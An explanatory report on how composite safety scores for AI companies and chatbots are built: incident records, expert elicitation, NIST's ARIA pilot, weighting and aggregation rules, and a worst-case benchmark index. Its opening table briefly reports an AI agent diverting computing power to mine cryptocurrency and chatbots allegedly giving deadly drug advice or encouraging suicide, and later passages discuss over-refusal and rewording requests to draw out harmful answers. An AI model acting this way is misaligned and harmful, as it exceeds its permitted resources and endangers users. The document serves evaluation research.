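| Company | Incident or allegation | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hackers used Claude Code in an espionage campaign | Anthropic's own report |
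| OpenAI | ChatGPT allegedly told a 19-year-old that a fatal drug combination was safe | Parents' lawsuit |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini allegedly drove a 36-year-old man to suicide | Father's lawsuit |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg allegedly approved romantic chatbots for minors | State lawsuit |
| xAI | Grok made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks | Outside researchers |
| DeepSeek | An open database exposed over a million records | Security company |
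| Z.ai | A chatbot collected more user data than people had authorised | Chinese government agency |
| Alibaba Cloud | An AI agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency | Company research paper |
| Mistral | Hackers stole source code and training data | Hackers' threat, confirmed by Mistral |

These entries are so different that counting them would make little sense. The xAI entry covers millions of images, while the OpenAI and Google entries each concern one death. Mistral was the victim of its incident. Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud disclosed theirs, so a count would penalise them compared with a company that had not disclosed its own.

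Responsibility can also be unclear. The Google entry includes lawsuits over Character.AI, a separate company founded by former Google employees. One plaintiff called Google a "co-creator" of the product, which Google disputes, and that case settled in 2026. In Meta's case, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Meta had asked the court to exclude mentions of AI chatbots from the trial, and nothing in the grading sheet shows that chatbots influenced the verdict.

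The sheets describe deaths of users only for OpenAI and Google. Other companies' chatbots aren't necessarily safer, because a death enters such a record only if relatives find the conversations, connect them with what happened and go to a lawyer or journalist. Families in countries with fewer lawsuits, or whose stories the English-language press doesn't cover, are less likely to appear. The institute notes that wrongful-death suits have multiplied, which could reflect more deaths, more users or more families who know that they can sue.

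The number of public cases is roughly a product:

public cases = users × rate of harm × share of cases that become public

The grading sheets give only examples of public cases, without user numbers. Suppose two companies, with 800 million and 20 million users, each have one serious case a year per 10 million users, and one case in ten becomes public. The larger company will average eight public cases a year and the smaller 0.2, so the smaller company's record will most likely be empty in any given year, although the two products are equally dangerous per user.

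Dividing by the number of users only partly solves the problem. The large company's public rate is one case per 100 million users. The small company has no public cases, but that is consistent with a rate of up to about 15 per 100 million at 95% confidence, so its product could be far more dangerous than its competitor's without anyone being able to tell. Dividing by users also doesn't account for cases that never become public.

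Incident records are better at showing that a kind of harm can happen, and how a company responds, than at showing how common it is. OpenAI employees reportedly flagged an account eight months before its owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, and later changed its rules for doing so. An expert can grade a response like this without knowing how common such cases are.

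### Education as a downstream effect

Effects on education are harder to attribute than harm to a single user, because they depend on teachers, other pupils and what a school does about AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford SCALE review published in November, drew on a repository of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52 of these, about 3%, met the review's standard for testing cause and effect.

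Of 868 papers newly added to the repository, 201 were randomised trials or used another design that can separate cause from correlation. A language model helped choose 97 of these for human review, and the reviewers accepted 32, bringing the total to 52 with the 20 from an earlier review. The true number of qualifying studies is probably somewhat higher, because the language model may have discarded some good ones and the repository relies mainly on preprints.

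Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Another study used data from an online maths platform, where students could easily paste text problems into a chatbot but not problems based on graphs. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and did worse on them in supervised tests. The graph problems served as a comparison group because any other change at the time, such as a weaker intake of students, should have affected both kinds of problem.

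This is good evidence that chatbots can reduce learning, but it doesn't show which company's chatbot reduces it most. The same product may help a student who asks for an explanation and hold back one who asks for the answer. Most of the new studies also took place in universities rather than schools. Some found that gains lasted between three days and a week, but Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether AI produces long-term gains. A score for each company based on these findings would be mostly guesswork.

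### Asking experts for ranges

When the data are this thin, the builder of a composite score can ask experts to estimate the harm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers already do something similar when they assign letter grades, but the grades don't show how sure each reviewer was, and the published method doesn't include a check on how well reviewers judge such things.

In structured expert elicitation, the organiser starts with a question precise enough to have a true answer, such as "Of 1,000 adults who use System A every day for a year, how many more will become depressed than if they hadn't used it?" Each expert privately gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The experts may then discuss their reasons and revise their answers, still privately, so that nobody has to defend a number in front of colleagues.

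The organiser also asks test questions with known answers. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer to nine questions out of ten is well calibrated, while one whose ranges contain only three is badly overconfident. The organiser can then give the better-calibrated experts more weight. In this hypothetical example, a negative number means that System A prevents depression:

| | Low end | Best estimate | High end | Weight |
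|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 (9 of 10 correct) | −5 | 2 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Expert 2 (6 of 10 correct) | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Expert 3 (3 of 10 correct) | 25 | 30 | 35 | 0.1 |
| Pooled with equal weights | 7 | 14 | 28 | |
| Pooled with the weights shown | −0.5 | 7 | 24.5 | |

With equal weights, the pooled range excludes zero harm from System A, mainly because of Expert 3, who was very sure and had the worst record. With the calibrated weights, zero harm is just inside the range. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges usually gives a narrower result than pooling methods that preserve the disagreement between experts.

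An expert who is well calibrated on test questions about the incidence of depression may still be bad at predicting how a new chatbot affects people. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking experts to predict the results of trials that are about to be published. Experts who have all read the same news stories may also be wrong in the same direction, and no weighting will correct that. Still, experts can give a range for every system in a ranking, and the ranges show readers how uncertain the experts are.

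### NIST's pilot with ordinary users

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to measure model behaviour and people's experience together. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing: fixed prompts check what an application can do, red teamers try to break its safeguards, and field testers use it as an ordinary person might.

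The pilot used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. An application that discussed television series had to avoid spoilers, which represented private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, and a travel planner had to avoid confident falsehoods. Annotators judged 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier:

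| | Travel planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application with a different task. Comparisons within a column are more informative. The meal planner did much worse on fixed prompts than with ordinary users, while the television application did better on fixed prompts. Some of this may be chance, as the meal planner had only eight fixed prompts and the television application three. The field scores also include the testers' own opinions, but the pattern is the same when only the annotators' judgements are counted. A scorecard based only on fixed prompts could therefore have underrated the meal planner and overrated the television application.

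The annotators' judgements were uncertain. They said safeguards had broken in 29% of their definite answers before NIST's calibration step and in 18% of the calibrated ones, although the two sets may not cover the same conversations. NIST has left measurement uncertainty and the weighting of indicators for later work.

In its plans for ARIA, NIST hoped that field testing would show whether, how often and for whom an application had a good or bad impact. The pilot didn't show this, because it asked people straight after a session whether they would cook the suggested meal and didn't find out whether they cooked it or became ill. Following testers for some weeks, and replacing spoilers with a subject such as medication or loneliness, would bring the method much closer to measuring user harm. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that the programme isn't a certification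 scheme, so companies don't have to take part.

### What could enter a score now

None of these sources has an exact figure for user harm that a builder could copy into the table for Systems A and B. Several could still contribute in a more limited form:

| Source | Usable form |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Evidence for which model behaviours should gain or lose points |
| Company usage data | Rates of bad responses, adjusted for topic, from companies that use the same classifier |
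| Incident records | A grade for the company's response, and a warning beside the score |
| Education studies | A written note beside the score |
| Expert elicitation | A range for each system |
| Field tests like ARIA's | A component named after the task, if every system has taken the same test |

Elicitation is the only method that could fill the user-harm row for both systems without new data from their developers. Once the organiser has fixed how many extra cases of depression each point on the scale represents, elicitation might produce ranges such as 20 to 80 for A and 50 to 90 for B. Adjusted rates from a shared classifier would allow a better comparison. The main obstacle is that companies would have to agree to run the classifier and publish the results, including the bad ones.

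## Setting weights for poorly measured components

Suppose the builder enters the middle of each range for user harm, which is 50 for System A and 70 for System B. With four equal weights, A scores 76.25 and B scores 73.75. If user harm gets half the total weight instead, A scores 67.5 and B scores 72.5. The evidence is the same in both cases, so which chatbot scores higher depends on how much the builder thinks harm to users should count.

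### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights determines how many points gained on one component offset a point lost on the other. If refusing harmful requests has a weight of 0.4 and protection from user harm has a weight of 0.1, a one-point gain on refusals offsets a four-point loss on protection from user harm.

Builders of composite scores often ask for weights as if they were statements of importance. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of budget allocation, in which experts distribute 100 tokens among the components, giving more to the important ones. An expert who gives refusals 40 tokens and user harm 10 may only mean that refusals matter more. But the formula then lets a one-point gain on refusals offset a four-point loss on user harm, a trade the expert might have rejected if asked directly.

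The rate of exchange also depends on the scales. Suppose a system gets 100 for user harm if it causes no extra depression and 0 if it causes 50 extra cases per 1,000 users, so each point equals half a case per 1,000. For refusals, each point is one percentage point of harmful requests. With equal weights, refusing one percentage point more of these requests makes up for half a case of depression per 1,000 users. If the builder moves the bottom of the user-harm scale to 100 cases, the same gain in refusals makes up for a whole case, so user harm counts half as much even though the weights are still equal. With min-max scaling, the rate can change when a system enters or leaves the ranking.

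### Stated and effective weight

A component's stated weight is the share of the total that the makers of a score assign to it. Its effective weight is how much it contributes to differences in the total, and this can be far from the stated weight.

A component's influence on the total score depends on its spread as well as its weight. Suppose a score has two uncorrelated components with equal weights, and the standard deviation is 20 points for refusals and 5 for user harm. Refusals then account for 94% of the variance in the total (400/425) and user harm for 6%. Hard-to-measure components can easily have a small spread, because cautious experts may grade most systems near the middle and filling gaps with an average also reduces variation.

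Correlation between components can also make a component's influence differ from its stated weight. In an example from Paruolo and colleagues, a university dean gives equal weights to publications, teaching and administration, which all have the same spread. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for teaching but only 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that publications count for too little. The same problem would affect an AI score that gave equal weights to three related refusal tests and one user-harm component, all with the same spread. If the tests had correlations of 0.7 with one another and none with user harm, user harm would account for 12% of the variance in the total, about half its stated weight of 25%.

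An older formula for the effective weight of a component is:

effective weight = covariance of (weight × component) with the total / variance of the total

These shares add up to 100%, but a share can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the main effect, which is the share by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if the component were the same for everyone. It equals the squared correlation between the component and the total when their relationship is a straight line, and it also works for curved relationships. Main effects can add up to more than 100% when components are correlated.

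They calculated main effects for six well-known rankings, including the Times Higher Education Supplement's university ranking, the Human Development Index and the Sustainable Society Index. These are some of the results:

| Ranking | Component | Stated weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2008 | Employers' opinions | 10% | 54% |
| Universities, 2008 | Teachers per student | 20% | 21% |
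| Human development, 2009 | School enrolment | 11% | 81% |
| Human development, 2009 | GDP per person | 33% | 84% |
| Sustainable society | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 67% |
| Sustainable society | Sustainable world | 29% | 9% |

If the main effects in the university ranking are rescaled to add up to 100%, teachers per student gets 9%, less than half its stated weight. The four components of the Human Development Index are so closely correlated that each ranks countries in roughly the same order, and the weights hardly matter. Some components of the Sustainable Society Index are negatively correlated, so they partly cancel out.

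The comparison exaggerates the mismatch somewhat. Even for unrelated components with equal spread, a component with twice the weight has four times the main effect, because variance depends on the square of the weight. A low effective weight also isn't necessarily a mistake. If every chatbot protected its users equally well, user harm shouldn't affect the ranking, however much it mattered.

Changing the weights can't always give each component its intended influence. Suppose two components have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, and the builder wants the first to have four times the influence of the second. Even with a weight of zero, the second would have a main effect of 81%, because systems that do well on the first nearly always do well on the second. Only a negative weight could reduce it enough, and then systems would lose points for better results on the second component. Paruolo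 and colleagues calculated the weights that would produce the intended importance in five of their rankings, and four of the five needed at least one negative weight.

The Future of Life Institute's six domains each have a stated weight of 16.7%. Applying the covariance formula to the rounded letter grades in its Summer 2026 index gives effective weights of about 20% for governance, 15% for current harms and 11% for existential safety. Six of the nine companies got an F in existential safety and none scored above a D+, so the domain with the worst grades has the least influence on the ranking. This unequal influence is reasonable for comparing companies, but it may surprise readers who expect each domain to count equally.

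### The weight of an incident record

Some scores have no stated weight for each component, but readers can still calculate what an equal split would give. In the Summer 2026 index, the record of safety incidents is one of nine indicators in one of six equal domains. If a reviewer weights the nine equally, the record counts for 1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54 of the total, or about 1.9%. Dropping from an A (4.0) to an F (0) on it would lower a company's total by 4/54, or about 0.07 points. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was 0.38 points, about five times as much.

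Under the same assumption, the openness of a company's whistleblowing policy would count for 1/24 of the score, or 4.2%, because its domain has only four indicators. Publishing the policy would count more than twice as much as every reported death, leak and attack combined. The number of indicators in a domain also changes over time. The Future of Life Institute's previous edition had seven in Current Harms, so each would have counted for 1/42, or 2.4%, before the institute added two more.

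Reviewers were free to choose other weights. If all of them had graded the domain on incidents alone, the incident record would have had a weight of 1/6, and the same fall from A to F would have lowered a company's score by 0.67 points, more than Anthropic's lead. Since incidents lowered some grades, the actual weight was probably above 1/54, but we can't tell from the published grades how far above.

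### Low importance and poor measurement

The builder of a composite score might give user harm a low weight because they judge it less important than the other components, or because the data on it are poor. The first reason is a value judgement, while better research could change the second. AI Lab Watch's weights reflect both reasons.

Discounting poor data has a good statistical justification. A component's reliability is the share of the variance in its recorded results that reflects real differences between systems. If the true results have a variance of 100 and the errors have a variance of 150, reliability is 100/250 = 0.4. The errors spread out the results, which raises the component's effective weight, but most of that influence is noise.

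The usual correction, called shrinkage, moves each result towards the average of its group:

estimate = reliability × recorded result + (1 − reliability) × group average

With a reliability of 0.4 and a group average of 60, shrinkage changes a recorded result of 20 to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44. The adjustment is upward because a very low result from a noisy measure is probably low partly by chance. Across the group, shrinkage reduces the typical error from about 12 points to about 8.

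If the system's true value really is 20, the shrunken estimate of 44 is 24 points too high, and with a weight of 0.25 it adds six undeserved points to the total. Shrinkage minimises the average error, counting overestimates and underestimates equally. For a safety score, though, missing a dangerous chatbot may be much worse than underrating a safe one.

The estimate also depends on the group. If the system is a companion app and companion apps average 35, the estimate for the same result of 20 is 29. Reliability can also differ between companies. With a result of 20, a company with detailed user studies and a reliability of 0.9 would get 24, while one with a flimsy study would get 44.

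Shrinking the results has the same effect on the ranking as lowering the weight. With a weight of 0.25, user harm adds 0.25 × (0.4 × result + 36) to the total, which is 0.1 × result + 9. Every system gets the same nine points, so only the 0.1 × result term affects the ranking. A builder who shrinks the results and also lowers the weight because the data are poor discounts user harm twice.

It is better to publish the importance and the reliability separately. If user harm has an importance of 25% and a reliability of 0.4, each recorded point adds 0.1 to the total. If a better study raises the reliability to 0.8, each point adds 0.2, and nobody has to reconsider how much user harm matters. The builder should also publish the original result of 20 for cautious readers.

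### Ways to choose the weights

The simplest choice is equal weights. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index uses them, and so does the overall grade described in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*. Equal weights still reflect the builder's choices, because a topic split into more components gets more total weight. A score with three tests of refusal and one of user harm gives refusal 75% of the weight. If the builder merges the three refusal tests into one component, refusal gets 50%.

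Experts can set unequal weights based on how important they judge each component to be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports how SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks. The researchers used 65 criteria in four dimensions. Each dimension counts for 25% of the total, and they weighted the criteria within it by their own judgement of importance. They published every weight and the reasons for each score, so readers can replace any weight they disagree with. This openness is especially useful because SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework, which came third.

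Their figures also show how far a component's effective weight can differ from its stated weight. The search for previously unknown risks has a stated weight of 5% (20% of one dimension), but all 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on it, so it can change the gap between two companies' overall scores by at most 0.5 points. Risk culture has half that weight, 2.5%, but its scores range from 3% to 63%, so it can change the gap by up to 1.5 points.

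The weights can instead come from a statistical method such as principal component analysis, which can find the weights that make the total vary as much as possible. Paruolo and colleagues point out that such weights don't reflect anyone's values and are hard to explain. User harm might get almost no weight just because it wasn't correlated with the other components.

Letting readers set the weights works well when their needs differ. A school might give user harm a weight of 40%, while a company that processes invoices might give it 5%. But readers who don't know what to choose will probably keep the default, so the builder still has to pick a sensible one. Readers may also believe that a 40% weight gives a component 40% of the influence on the score, which is often untrue.

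"Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each system the weights that make it look best compared with the others. This can be fair for countries, which may have good reasons to pursue different goals. For safety, it lets each company play down its worst component. With no limits on the weights, A could put all the weight on refusals and B all of it on user harm, and both would get a perfect score because each is the better of the two on its chosen component. A minimum weight for each component reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

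The table compares some of these methods, again using 50 and 70 for user harm. In the last row, each system's best component gets 70% of the weight and its other three get 10% each.

| Method | Weight on user harm | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on four components | 25% | 76.25 | 73.75 |
| Equal weights on user harm and the average of the other three | 50% | 67.5 | 72.5 |
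| School's own weights | 40% | 71 | 73 |
| Invoice company's own weights | 5% | 83.25 | 74.75 |
| Benefit of the doubt, with a 10% minimum | 10% | 84.5 | 77.5 |

A does best under the method that uses the weights most favorable to it, because that method can give little weight to user harm, A's weakest component. For a score meant to warn people about hard-to-measure harms, expert weights with published reasons are probably the best default, with an option for readers to change them. The experts should answer questions about trade-offs, such as how many more harmful answers they would accept to prevent one case of depression. Any set of weights implies an answer to such questions, even if some people find them distasteful.

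### Two opposite errors in one number

A score that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones also sets how much answering a harmful request counts relative to refusing a harmless one. A model that becomes more cautious will usually refuse more requests of both kinds. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a test that, like OR-Bench, checks for both errors, using harmless prompts paired with unsafe lookalikes.

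In the earlier example, refusals had two thirds of the weight. With that weighting, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones gets the same safety score as one that refuses 85% and answers 90%, even though the first is overcautious and the second answers three times as many harmful requests.

The weight also implies how many wrong refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and that number depends on what people ask. Suppose that out of every 1,000 requests, one is harmful and 50 are harmless but sound dangerous. Then 1% of the harmful requests is 0.01 requests, and 2% of the 50 harmless ones is one request. The score counts these equally, so one harmful answer counts as much as 100 wrong refusals. If only five of the 1,000 requests are harmless but sound dangerous, one harmful answer counts as much as ten.

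Either number would be far too low for instructions that help someone make a nerve agent, and perhaps too high for an insulting joke. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, avoids the problem by diagnosing the two errors separately instead of combining them on one performance scale. A builder who needs a single score could set a different weight for each subject and publish both error rates beside the total.

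### How much weights contribute to disagreement

Evidence from corporate sustainability ratings suggests that other choices in building a score usually matter more than its weights, although arguments often focus on the weights because they are easy to see and change. Agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters often disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 firms, mainly using data from 2014. The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while credit ratings have a correlation of about 0.99.

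The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices or product safety. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave each category and divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same category differently | 56% |
| Scope | One agency includes a category that another leaves out | 38% |
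| Weights | Agencies give a shared category different weights | 6% |

Measurement still accounted for the largest part of the disagreement with another set of categories or with data from 2017. With another method of calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still played a minor role, even though agencies' weights could differ greatly. KLD and Moody's had none of their three most heavily weighted categories in common, yet weights caused only 10% of the disagreement between them.

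The 6% figure slightly understates the effect of weighting decisions, because the researchers count leaving out a category as a difference in scope, even though it is the same as giving that category a weight of zero. They also entered zero when an agency had no data on a firm in a category, so some of the disagreement about measurement may come from missing data. As the reversals between A and B illustrate, weights could matter more in AI scores, which often have six or seven components rather than dozens.

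When two AI scorecards conflict, readers should first check what each one covers and how it measures the components they share. SaferAI's scores put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind far ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to scope, since they graded only the commitments in published frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also considered things like safety research. Changing the weights on shared criteria would not remove that difference in scope.

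Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which an agency that rated a firm highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. This explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Experts who grade AI companies could easily do the same, giving a company they trust a good grade for user harm without much evidence about its users. The user harm grade would then correlate more closely with the other components, which would raise its effective weight even though it added little new information.

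Agreeing on how to measure user harm would therefore probably do more to reconcile AI scorecards than agreeing on its weight. But agreeing too early has risks. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, leave it open to manipulation by firms and discourage research into better ones.

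## Aggregation rules that keep good results from hiding bad ones

A weighted average lets good results on some components offset a bad result on another, which is called compensation. For protection from user harm, the lowest scores that the evidence allows are 20 for System A and 50 for System B. A's average is then (90 + 80 + 85 + 20) / 4 = 68.75, and B's is (80 + 75 + 70 + 50) / 4 = 68.75. Someone who saw only the averages would think the two chatbots were equally safe.

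Different weights would break this tie, but no set of weights removes the problem. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a short proof. It concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, but it applies to any weighted average:

1. Choose a critical component with a weight of w, where w is less than 1.
2. Let one system score 0 on it and 100 on everything else. Its total is 100(1 − w).
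3. Let another system score b on every component, so that its total is b.
4. If b is above 0 but below 100(1 − w), the first system has the higher total, although it is worse on the critical component.

With a weight of 0.25, the first system averages 75 and ranks above one that scores 70 on everything. Even with a weight of 0.9, it averages 10 and ranks above one that scores 5 on everything. Lonkar concludes that an average can rank systems that already meet the safety requirements, but shouldn't be used to decide whether they meet them.

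Several other rules limit compensation. This is what they do to A and B at the same low values:

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 68.75 | 68.75 |
| Geometric mean | 59.1 | 67.7 |
| Average minus a penalty for unevenness | 64.4 | 68.1 |
| Minimum | 20 | 50 |
| Pass mark of 40 on each component, then the average | Not ranked | 68.75 |
| Total capped at 60 if any component is below 40 | 60 | 68.75 |

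All of them put B ahead, but each has weaknesses of its own.

### Geometric means and penalties

The geometric mean multiplies the components instead of adding them. With n equally weighted components, it is the nth root of their product:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

In an equally weighted geometric mean of four components, halving any one of them lowers the score by about 16%, whether it drops from 80 to 40 or from 20 to 10. Each lost point therefore lowers the score more when the component is already low.

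The best-known precedent is the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. In 2010 it switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean of the three. UNDP's *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010) explains that the change was meant to make it harder for a high achievement in one dimension to offset a low one in another.

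As a side effect, the switch to a geometric mean lowered the extra income needed to offset a one-year loss of life expectancy in the index for all but eight of 169 countries (Ravallion 2011, *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*). In Zimbabwe, the poorest, this amount was $0.51 per person per year, so a policy that raised incomes by $0.52 and shortened the average life by a year would have raised the country's score. The amount was so low because Zimbabwe's income was close to the index's zero point of $163, where a small gain in income raises the geometric mean sharply.

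An AI score that used the geometric mean would also give the most weight to whichever component is lowest, even if another matters more. For System A, with 90 on refusals and 20 on user harm, a one-point gain on user harm is worth about 4.5 points on refusals, as someone worried about users would want. But for a system with 10 on refusals and 80 on user harm, a one-point gain on refusals is worth about eight points on user harm.

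The geometric mean still lets high scores compensate for low ones. A system with three components at 100 and one at 30 gets 74.0, which beats a system that scores 70 on all four. The weak component would have to fall to about 24 to remove that lead. The OECD notes that compensation is weaker when the total score is low, which gives poor performers a stronger reason to fix their worst component. But it considers neither the geometric nor the arithmetic mean suitable if the builder has decided that a gain on one goal can't make up for a loss on another.

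With a geometric mean, a zero on any component also makes the whole score zero. Min-max scaling gives the worst system on each component a zero, even if it is only slightly worse than the others. A builder who uses a geometric mean should therefore set the zero point at a level that is intolerable.

Another approach keeps the arithmetic mean but subtracts a penalty for unevenness. In the Mazziotta-Pareto index, which Mazziotta (2024), in *The perfect composite index does not exist*, describes, the total is:

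total = M − S²/M

M is the average of a system's component scores and S is their standard deviation. The adjusted version of the index first converts each component to a scale that runs from about 70 to 130. Converted back to the scale used here, the penalty is 4.3 points for A and 0.7 for B. An index builder can publish the average and the penalty separately, so readers can see how many points each system loses for uneven results.

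The size of the penalty depends heavily on the scale. If the builder applies the formula directly to results from 0 to 100, A loses 11.7 points instead of 4.3. On that scale, improving one component can lower the total. A system with components of 20, 20, 20 and 40 gets 22, but if its developer raises the last component to 80, the total falls to 15.7. The 70-to-130 scale prevents this when there are four components, but not when there are many. The formula also penalizes an unusually good result as unevenness, which makes little sense if the aim is to catch dangerous weaknesses.

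### Minimums, pass marks and caps

The strictest rule uses a system's lowest component score as its total. High scores then can't offset a low one, but the total also ignores the other components. B's total is 50, the same as for a system that scores 50 on all four components, and B's developer could let its refusal score drop from 80 to 50 without lowering the total.

Some methods avoid compensation by comparing systems on each component and ignoring the size of the gaps. The simplest version for two systems adds up the weights of the components on which each system is better, and the higher total wins. A beats B on three of four equally weighted components, so A would win even if its user-harm score were zero. A method can therefore be non-compensatory in the technical sense and still hide the harm.

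Pass marks keep more of the information. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars up to five stars for safety, scores each car out of 100 in each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) requires at least 80% in every stage for five stars, 70% for four, and so on down to 40% for one. To give manufacturers time, the marks are lower for safe driving in 2026 and 2027 and for crash avoidance in 2026. Euro NCAP uses a weighted average of the stages only to choose the best cars of the year. If these pass marks, without the temporary reductions, applied to chatbots, A would get no stars at its lowest plausible value and B would get two.

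Points can still offset one another within a stage. Rear impact is worth only five of the 100 points for crash protection, so a car could fail it completely and still score 95. Euro NCAP therefore caps a car at four stars if it has a red result for any of the listed body regions, including the neck in a rear impact.

It also makes some credit conditional. A car gets no points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists unless it earns at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting those it hits. An AI scorecard could similarly withhold credit for answering mental-health questions until a chatbot passes a test with simulated users in distress.

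When a rating uses pass marks, a small difference in score near the boundary can change the result. Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so a car with 79.879 gets 79 and misses the 80% mark. To make the rating more stable, Euro NCAP lets a car transfer up to five surplus points between adjacent stages, but only among the first three. An AI scorecard could allow similarly limited compensation between components that address similar risks.

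A score based on an average can also include a cap. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) rates hospitals from one to five stars, with safety making up 22% of the underlying score. CMS was concerned that some hospitals got five stars despite being in the worst quarter for safety. Its *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2025) limits hospitals in that quarter to four stars in 2026. From 2027, they lose one star whatever their rating, down to a minimum of one star.

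CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) reports that the 2026 cap lowered the ratings of only 15 of 3,203 hospitals, since most hospitals with poor safety results hadn't earned five stars anyway. The 2027 rule will affect many more. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports that it would have changed 459 of 2,847 ratings based on 2024 data. Because the rule is relative, some hospitals will always be in the worst quarter, even if all of them become safe. An AI scorecard with nine companies would do better to use a fixed threshold for harm.

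### The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index

EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, published in September 2026, lets readers replace average results with worst-case ones (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*). The index covers 18 AI models and uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted into four categories from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

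The researchers first give a model each item as published, but leave this result out of the score because the model may have seen the item in training. They then change the wording, tone or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. They also place the request in a realistic work setting with documents and a conversation history. The average score uses all the results from these altered versions, while the worst-case score averages only the lowest result for each item.

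Scores fell by between 14.8 and 36.6 points under the worst-case rule. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, but it was much easier to get a bad answer from Llama by changing the request. For most models, though, the rule lowered the score but had little effect on the ranking, and none of the 18 moved by more than two places.

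Worst-case scoring applies only across versions of the same item, so a good result on one item can still offset a bad result on another, and a good category can offset a bad one. On the dashboard's company page, whose figures match the worst-case results, xAI scores 59.6 and Z.ai scores 59.3. xAI leads because of better results on weapons and cyber offence, although it scores lower than Z.ai on harmful manipulation (41.4 compared with 48.1) and loss of control (60.2 compared with 65.0). A geometric mean of the four categories would reverse the order, with 58.4 for xAI and 58.9 for Z.ai.

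The dashboard uses a geometric mean to combine safety with capability, if readers choose to include capability. With equal weights, a model with a safety score of 20 and a capability score of 10 gets the square root of 20 × (100 − 10), or 42.4. A model with 60 for safety and 70 for capability gets the same score. Low capability can therefore make up for unsafe behaviour. This makes some sense for cyberattacks, which a weak model may be unable to carry out, but a chatbot doesn't need to be especially capable to encourage a delusion.

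The worst-case score also depends on how many versions of each item the researchers try. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of five versions, independently. Its average score is 90, but its worst-case score is 59, because it passes all five versions of only 59% of items (0.9⁵). With ten versions, the worst-case score would fall to 35. A model that always fails the same 10% of items would score 90 on both measures, however many versions the researchers tried. Researchers have good reason to count the worst result for misuse, since an attacker can keep rewording a request until something works. Someone in distress who asks once faces a risk closer to the average.

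Some of the worst results may come from faulty test items. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those on harmful manipulation did. Emmerson and colleagues say that manipulation items are hard to rewrite without changing what they test. They also say that some harms may be weakly represented or absent, and none of the four categories covers worsened mental health or dependence in individual users.

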